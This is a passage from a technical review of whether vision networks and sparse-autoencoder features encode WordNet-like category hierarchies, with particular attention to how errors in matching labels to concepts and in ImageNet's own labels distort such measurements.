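A depth of 1 corresponds to a kingdom, 2 to a phylum and 4 to an order. The study concludes that the autoencoder's levels can be aligned with the taxonomy, but the trend is weak, with average depth increasing by less than one level from the first group to the last. Features in the first group should have been about as wide as a kingdom, but they were narrower than those in the second group. The first group's average comes from just three features. The study also used only the strongest images, so it has the same weakness as the early surveys of units.

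### When a narrow feature replaces a wide one

The penalty on using many features can prevent an autoencoder from finding a broad category. Suppose a layer represents a robin as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for birds in general and one for what distinguishes robins. Separate features for them add 2 to the penalty term before multiplying by λ, while a single feature along their sum adds only √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favors using one robin feature and leaving the bird feature inactive, even though the layer contains the bird direction. A researcher would then find a bird feature that responds to most birds but not to robins.

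Researchers call this absorption. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for it in features from the image encoders of CLIP ViT-L/14, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. They did not test a convolutional classifier. For most types of autoencoder, they made one feature the parent of another if it was usually active when the other was. They then checked, among other things, whether the child was more specific than the parent and whether stronger activity in the child went with stronger activity in the parent.

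With CLIP, a standard autoencoder's hierarchy contained 2,120 features, but only about 80 were at the third level or deeper. A Matryoshka autoencoder that varied the number of active features had 3,341, with 1,147 at those depths. Most hierarchies from other types of autoencoder had only two levels. Even when a parent feature and its child were both active, the parent tended to respond more weakly when the child responded more strongly, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption.

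They also tested an autoencoder with a built-in hierarchy. Its parent features were reliably active with their children, but the children were generally no more specific than the parents. Like the groups that researchers derived from a knowledge graph, this hierarchy was imposed, and it did not make the features meaningful.

The missing levels may result from the autoencoder's penalty, so they do not show that a network lacks broad categories. But results from transformers trained without class labels, or with captions, are only indirect evidence about convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's narrow classes.

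### What visual similarity could explain

Most of the structure these studies found could arise because related things look alike, even if the network doesn't represent the category itself. Texture could account for much of this. Ahn and colleagues made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. None of their trained networks relied more on shape than on texture when identifying superordinate categories.

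Statistics can estimate how much appearance explains. Let r_NW be the correlation between similarity in the network and similarity in WordNet, and let r_NV and r_VW be the correlations of each with visual similarity. The correlation that remains after we account for visual similarity is

(r_NW − r_NV × r_VW) / √((1 − r_NV²)(1 − r_VW²))

The highest correlation with WordNet that Horta and colleagues report for an ordinary network is 0.54. Visual similarity could explain this entire result if it had a correlation of 0.6 with WordNet and 0.9 with the network, because the product of those correlations is 0.54. If its correlation with the network were 0.7 instead, the partial correlation between the network and WordNet, controlling for visual similarity, would be about 0.21. Visual similarity is hard to measure separately because people who rate how alike two animals look also know what the animals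 are.

Cases where appearance and taxonomy disagree are more informative. WordNet places whales with mammals, although they look more like sharks. The whale feature in DINOv2 shows that the network can group two kinds of whale, but a researcher would also need to check whether whales are closer to dogs and cows than to sharks. In one of the hierarchies Grandien and colleagues examined, angels appeared among the birds, probably because of their wings and feathers. Another grouped swimming pools with billiard tables under "pool". These do not look much alike, but they share a word, and CLIP learned from captions. A network trained only on ImageNet's class labels has no captions to learn such a connection from.

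Separate scores for parts of the taxonomy would also help. Horta and colleagues give one score for the whole tree and plan to provide more detail in future. If appearance explains the structure, the match with WordNet should be good for birds and poor for devices. Alsallakh and colleagues found that no unit stood out for devices, which is consistent with this prediction, but a pattern across the whole layer could still group them. If the layer grouped devices as well as it groups birds, and the devices did not simply share backgrounds, visual similarity would be a much less convincing explanation.

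## How labels are matched to concepts, and what goes wrong

Comparisons with WordNet depend on matching a dataset's or network's labels to concepts in the graph, a step that most papers describe in a sentence or two. A bad match can make a unit seem to represent a broad category when it doesn't, or hide a category that the network does encode.

Following one label shows where this can happen. PASCAL-Part contains outlines of the left front legs of cats. Broden gives the pixels inside them two object and part labels, "cat" and "leg". Massidda and Bacciu tie "cat" to a synset in WordNet, and mask propagation then adds its pixels to the masks of wider concepts. With some levels left out, the route looks like this:

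```
left front cat leg                    PASCAL-Part
cat, leg                              Broden
cat.n.01                              WordNet synset
feline → carnivore → animal           wider concepts
```

Massidda and Bacciu tied only object labels to synsets, so "leg" goes no further than Broden.

### Merging the names of several datasets

The datasets in Broden use different names for the same things. Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and gave each merged label a single English word. They kept only labels with at least ten images. A rare animal outlined in only nine photographs would therefore be missing from the mask for animal, and responding to it would lower a unit's score for that concept.

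A single vague synonym can merge unrelated concepts. WordNet lists "machine" as a synonym for "car", so if another dataset used "machine" for a washing machine, the merging rule would put cars and washing machines under one label. Bau and colleagues excluded 29 overly general synonyms, including "machine", but any they overlooked could still cause a bad merge.

"Tail" may be such a word. The dataset's web page, *pascal parts*, lists a tail among the parts of an aeroplane, and PASCAL-Part also has tails for birds, cats, dogs and horses. Bau and colleagues' rule would give all of them the label "tail", and their description of it mentions no exception. Suppose that animal tails cover 1,500 pixels and aeroplane tails cover 500:

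| Unit | IoU with its own kind of tail | IoU with the merged label |
|---|---|---|
| Active on 100 pixels of aeroplane tails only | 100/500 = 0.20 | 100/2,000 = 0.050 |
| Active on 75 pixels of animal tails only | 75/1,500 = 0.05 | 75/2,000 = 0.038 |

At Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, the aeroplane unit gets the label "tail" although it never responds to an animal, and the unit for animal tails gets no label. Someone looking for a part category shared by dogs and birds would draw the wrong conclusion about both units. PASCAL-Part's original labels name the kind of object, so using them to score each kind of tail separately fixes the problem.

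Wings raise the same problem. In the part lists that Dibitonto and colleagues used for HOLMES, an aeroplane's wing is labelled "artifact wing", which distinguishes it from a bird's wing.

Massidda and Bacciu count 672 object labels in Broden, while Bau and colleagues list 584. The two studies may have used different releases, in which case the same unit could get different labels in each.

### Choosing the sense of a word

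ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. Each has its own WordNet identifier, so the two stay separate as long as a researcher keeps the identifiers. If a program matches by name alone, both classes may end up under bird.

The effect of this error depends on the measure. ImageNet has 59 classes of bird. If the construction crane is wrongly added as a sixtieth, a perfect bird unit would appear to respond to 98.3% of bird images instead of all of them, which hardly matters. But a single odd class can greatly lower the coverage of Olson and colleagues' autoencoder features. If a feature responds to tractors and construction cranes, and the program has filed the crane under birds, the narrowest category that contains both classes is about as wide as "physical object". A fairly specific feature would then seem to respond to a small part of a very broad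 category.

Massidda and Bacciu's concept names show which WordNet sense they chose for each label. The most common concept in their clothing group is jersey.n.03, the noun's third sense, so a program that always took the first sense would have missed it. If they had chosen the sense that means a knitted fabric, the jersey units would have counted as fabric instead of clothing, and the clothing group would have lost its most common concept without any change in the network. They do not explain in the paper how they chose the senses, but they published the list, so other researchers can check it.

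For concept induction, Dalal and colleagues matched the names of annotated objects to classes from Wikipedia by spelling. They required an exact match, which is a Levenshtein distance of zero. Allowing a distance of one, meaning a single character inserted, deleted or substituted, would match "hen" to "pen" and "cat" to "car", but requiring an exact match misses pairs such as "crosswalk" and "cross walk".

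A label can also be matched to a concept that has the same spelling but a different meaning. If the only "crane" in the hierarchy is a bird, the search program counts a photograph of a building site with a crane as containing a bird. It could then propose "bird" for a unit that responds to building sites.

Dibitonto and colleagues collected pictures of animal parts from the web, and one of their search terms was ambiguous. After too many downloads for "sorrel head", a search engine might start to return plants and flowers, because sorrel is also a herb. They limited the downloads for each part to 40 images from Google and 60 from Bing, and added up to five similar-looking images for each downloaded image. They then removed duplicates (18% of the images) and outliers (11%), which left about 320 images per part. They had set the program in advance to treat 15% of the images as outliers, so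 the 11% doesn't measure how many pictures were wrong.

### Missing and duplicate concepts

Sometimes the graph or the network has no concept that fits. To test an ImageNet network on PASCAL-Part, Dibitonto and colleagues needed ImageNet classes for PASCAL's 20 kinds of object. They dropped person and potted plant, which have no counterpart among the 1,000 classes, and five more that lacked part annotations. The closest class may also be too narrow. For "horse", it is "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, so a grey horse may get a low score no matter which of its parts the researchers cover.

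Part lists can also omit parts. The HOLMES list for cows contains head, torso, leg and horn, but no tail, and the sheep list also lacks one. PASCAL-Part does include cow tails, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested them. Counting how many of the six animals share a tail from the HOLMES lists would give four, but this isn't evidence that cows and sheep lack tails or that the network doesn't encode them.

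When a class is missing from the knowledge base, HOLMES uses the parts listed for a broader class. This works well for seagulls, which get the parts of birds, but the broader class may have parts that the narrower one lacks. If a knowledge base included reptiles but not snakes, HOLMES would assign legs to snakes, search the web for pictures of snake legs, and train a classifier on the results.

Climbing to a more general concept can also make classes look more alike than they are. If the knowledge base has no separate entry for seagull or ostrich, both get the parts listed for bird, and a later count would show that the two classes share all their parts.

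Small animals cause a different mismatch. A search for "butterfly head" tends to return whole butterflies, so images labeled as a part show the entire animal. Dibitonto and colleagues therefore limited their ImageNet experiment to medium-sized and large animals and objects.

Duplicate concepts have the opposite effect, making a narrow unit look broad. ImageNet has a class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses". In WordNet, a sunglass is a lens for lighting fires with the sun's rays, but ImageNet's photographs for the class mostly show sunglasses. A unit that responds only to sunglasses will therefore respond to both classes. Because WordNet puts one under lenses and the other under spectacles, the narrowest category that contains both is something like "device". A researcher who relied on WordNet's graph could wrongly report that the unit responds to several kinds of device.

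Duplicate photographs can also make a unit seem to respond to more than one class. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) found that the images in each group of duplicates have different labels, which suggests that ImageNet's makers removed duplicates only within a class. If copies of one photograph are labelled as two breeds of dog, a unit that responds to this photograph seems to respond to both breeds.

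### Links that cover unequal distances

Links in WordNet don't all represent the same amount of difference, because lexicographers have put many levels between some animals and the wider category and few between others. This is why the direct score that Horta and colleagues use penalises a link directly from German shepherd to dog. If a network's tree placed ten breeds directly under dog, and WordNet divided them among groups such as shepherd dog and hound, the direct score for these breeds would be zero, although all ten links are true.

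Horta and colleagues' correlation between the network and WordNet is also sensitive to depth. They measured how close two classes are with path similarity, which uses the length of the shortest route between them:

similarity = 1 / (1 + number of links)

In WordNet, German shepherd and beagle are each three links below dog, so the path between them has six links. Robin is four links below bird and ostrich is two, so the path between them also has six. Both pairs therefore get a similarity of 1/7, or 0.14. But the two dogs are much more alike than the two birds, in appearance and in most other respects. A network that correctly represents the dogs as close together and the birds as far apart would have a lower correlation with WordNet as a result.

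### Concepts with several parents

A concept in WordNet can have several parents, so WordNet is not a tree. For example, it lists wheeled vehicles under both vehicle and container, since they hold people or goods, so a car counts as a container, along with bottles and baskets.

Mask propagation adds a concept's pixels to the masks of all its ancestors, so the container mask includes cars. Suppose cars cover 5,000 pixels and all other containers cover 1,000. A unit active on 500 pixels of cars has an IoU of 0.10 with car and 0.083 (500/6,000) with container. Massidda and Bacciu keep every concept above the cut-off, so their method would match this unit to container although it responds to no bottles. A unit active on 100 pixels of bottles and baskets would have an IoU of 0.10 with a container mask that excluded cars, but only 0.017 with the mask that includes them. Their method would not match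 this unit to container, although it is the better candidate.

The label "cat" has a related problem. WordNet puts dog under both canine and domestic animal. It also puts house cat under domestic animal, but not the broader synset cat.n.01, because that synset also covers wildcats. With Broden's labels, the mask for domestic animal would therefore include the dogs but not the cats, although most of the photographed cats are presumably pets. A unit that responded to both pet dogs and pet cats would score lower for domestic animal because of its response to cats.

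Classes with several parents in WordNet also limit how well a tree can agree with it. Horta and colleagues' clustering gives each class one parent. If their reference keeps both of dog's parents, canine and domestic animal, no extracted tree can contain both direct links. A tree could place dog under canine and canine under domestic animal, which would give dog the right higher categories but also make wolves domestic animals.

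Container is also a category defined by use. Containers hold things, but they can look as different as a bus and a bottle. If researchers find no unit for containers, the network may have failed to form a wide category, or WordNet's category may be one that most people would never use to sort photographs. Alsallakh and colleagues found no unit for devices, which could have the same two explanations.

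### Ten categories for a thousand classes

Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, faced these problems when they sorted all 1,000 ImageNet classes into ten groups. They wanted groups of similar size that people could easily identify with wide WordNet categories:

| Group | Classes |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 118 |
| Other mammals | 100 |
| Birds and reptiles | 95 |
| Fish, amphibians and invertebrates | 85 |
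| Devices, without musical instruments | 104 |
| Coverings (mostly clothes) and musical instruments | 111 |
| Containers (without vehicles), appliances and equipment | 99 |
| Transport and furnishings | 95 |
| Plants, fungi, food and implements | 96 |
| Constructions and everything else | 97 |

Pellegrini and Biroli probably grouped trumpets with trousers because they wanted groups of equal size. Twenty-one classes fitted more than one group, and they assigned each to one arbitrarily. Counts of the dog classes also differ. Ahn and colleagues count 120 breeds in ImageNet, and the difference may come from wild dogs such as the dingo, which WordNet places under canine but not under dog.

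Pellegrini and Biroli studied pruning, which removes a trained network's weakest weights. Their networks were fully connected, not convolutional, and worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels. A network trained on the ten meaningful groups reached over 36% accuracy. They also sorted the classes into ten arbitrary groups by the last digit of their number in the dataset. The best accuracy on those groups was 13%, where guessing gives about 10%. After pruning, the weights left in the first layer formed compact local patterns, similar to the filters of a convolutional network, but only when the groups were meaningful.

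The arbitrary assignments cannot explain this difference. The 21 classes are 2.1% of the total, so even if the network got credit for all of them by luck, its accuracy would rise by only about two percentage points, compared with a gap of 23. The assignments could matter more for a claim about one group. If ten of the 21 classes were in transport and furnishings, more than a tenth of that group would have been assigned arbitrarily.

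Pellegrini and Biroli also made ten groups in which about half the classes belonged together and the rest were random, in effect a very poor mapping. The accuracy and the local patterns both fell between those for the meaningful and the arbitrary groups. So a mapping with many errors can weaken a real effect without removing it. A weak match with WordNet may therefore come from either a bad mapping or a network with little structure.

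This experiment compares training tasks and does not test whether units represent the ten groups, but it would be useful to include similar arbitrary groups in such tests. If a unit or direction matches "coverings and musical instruments" about as well as it matches clothes alone, the match is little evidence that it encodes clothing.

### Looser matching and the number of relations

The clearest measurement of how much the matching rule matters comes from Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo, who looked for relations between unit labels in the CommonSense Knowledge Graph and checked them on photographs from Visual Genome. The two sources often use different names. One might record that a wheel is "part of" a bicycle where the other has a wheel "on" a bike. The researchers first required identical strings, then allowed looser matches, and counted the relations that they found in both sources:

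| Relations | Candidates from the graph | Identical strings | Looser matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action40, global | 339 | 7 | 51 |
| Action40, local | 2,495 | 23 | 166 |
| CIFAR-10, global | 137 | 1 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, local | 2,176 | 23 | 118 |

Looser matching makes the counts 5 to 15 times higher, although the network, photographs and graph stay the same. About 2% of Action40's global candidates have a match when the strings must be identical, and 15% do with looser matching.

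Some of the added relations must be correct, because requiring identical strings is very strict, but others may not be. Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo used three tools for looser matching and counted a relation if any of them found it, but did not give separate figures for each tool. Two are general language-processing libraries. The third, word2vec, represents words as vectors and gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. Opposites such as "above" and "below" often have similar contexts, so word2vec may match a relation to its reverse. Action40 has only 51 global relations even with looser matching, so someone could check them all by hand.

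The matching rule also affects how many relations passed the check more than once. The paper gives 8% for global relations and 9% for local ones. If these are percentages of all candidates, about 27 of Action40's 339 global candidates passed more than once, and at least 20 of those depended on looser matching, because matching identical strings found only seven. But 9% of the 2,495 local candidates is about 225, more than the 166 that looser matching found, so this reading doesn't fit the local figure. If the percentages refer to matched relations instead, 8% is about four relations.

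A matching rule that is too strict misses relations that the network may have learned, while one that is too loose adds relations for which there are no photographs. A loose rule may also cause the network to be checked on the wrong images. For example, if "arm of a chair" matches "arm of a person", photographs of people will be used to check whether the network has learned about chairs.

### Errors in ImageNet's own labels

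Matching a label to the right concept helps little if the photograph shows something else. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* estimates the error rate at about 20% in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers normally use for testing. Many photographs also show objects from several classes, but the original labels name only one.

Wide categories are less sensitive to some of these errors, because a robin labeled "hen" still counts as a bird. Errors that cross the category's boundary do matter, and even a low rate of them can have a large effect. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images are labeled as some kind of bird, but 25 of these show no bird. Of the other 9,500 images, 1% show a bird but are labeled as something else. A perfect bird unit would respond to 475 images from the first group and 95 from the second. Judged by the labels, it would miss 5% of the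 birds, and 17% of the images that activated it would be false alarms.

All the unit's apparent errors in this example are errors in the labels. Real units also make mistakes, but images on which a good unit seems to fail are still more likely than average to be mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar effect in ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 test images that are difficult for image classifiers. Half of them come from ImageNet, and of the 5,464 of these that the study could compare with newer annotations, 32% had no correct label. Selecting images that networks get wrong therefore tends to pick out mislabeled ones, so it is worth looking at some of a unit's false alarms when counting them.

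*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents ReImageNet, a newer set of labels for ImageNet's validation images. It allows several labels per image, adds boxes around the objects and revises the class definitions. The boxes could improve the approximate masks that Massidda and Bacciu made for ImageNet. However, the annotators marked only the objects that stood out when they first looked at an image. A small bird in the background may still have no label, and a unit that responds to it would still seem to be wrong. According to the same study, ImageNet's errors carry over into the test sets that other researchers have derived from it, so testing a unit on one of those sets is not an independent check.

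Some earlier corrections relied on networks. For ImageNet ReaL, a set of corrected labels, researchers accepted the original label if six networks all predicted it, so an error stayed if all six made the same mistake as the label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* points out that ReaL can also miss errors when no network predicted the right label. This matters particularly for research on what networks encode. Alsallakh and colleagues' results suggest that networks tend to recognise fish by the water around them. If so, they may all predict "fish" for a picture that shows only water, and if that label stays, a unit for water would look more like a unit for fish than it is.

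### Checking and improving the match

The most direct remedy is to check the senses by hand. The checker needs to see some images from each class as well as WordNet's definitions, because a definition such as the one for "sunglass" can be correct for the word but not match the photographs. For 1,000 classes this takes perhaps a few days, and once someone has published the list, others can correct it.

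A researcher can also test a whole mapping on units whose meaning is known. In an ImageNet network, the output neuron for robin should be labelled "robin" and, at a higher level of the hierarchy, "bird". If it gets other labels, either the labelling method or the mapping is wrong. Running the same test on the two "crane" neurons would reveal whether the bird and the machine have been confused.

Revising the hierarchy is more contentious. Researchers could remove the link between vehicles and containers, drop levels that few people use, and split groups whose members look nothing alike. The revised categories would be fairer targets for a network that receives only pixels. But the more closely the hierarchy follows appearance, the weaker the evidence that a network matching it has learned anything beyond appearance. A network that groups things purely by looks would match a purely visual hierarchy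 very well. Reporting results for both versions would make sense, as would keeping a separate test for cases such as whales, where WordNet's grouping differs from one based on appearance.

Reporting several mappings would help with other choices too. Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo's table already does this for string matching, so readers can see how unstable the counts are. A researcher could also assign ambiguous classes, like Pellegrini and Biroli's 21, at random many times and report the range of results. If a bird group appears under only one reasonable mapping, that mapping is a likely explanation for it, but if the group appears under all of them, the choice of mapping doesn't matter much.

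Open-vocabulary labelling methods such as CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens don't need the annotated datasets. They compare a unit's images with words or phrases from a list, so they don't depend on Broden's merged names. But the words on the list can still be ambiguous. CLIP represents the word "crane" by a single vector for both the bird and the machine, much like "pool" in Grandien and colleagues' hierarchy. A longer phrase, such as "a crane, a wading bird", would reduce the problem, but only if whoever wrote the list had noticed the ambiguity.

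The list also has to contain words at the right level. If it includes "robin" and "animal" but not "bird", the method cannot label a bird unit correctly, just as Network Dissection cannot name a concept that is missing from Broden. Because an open-vocabulary label is only a word, a researcher still has to match "robin" to a synset to find out that the unit belongs under bird, with the same risk of choosing the wrong synset.
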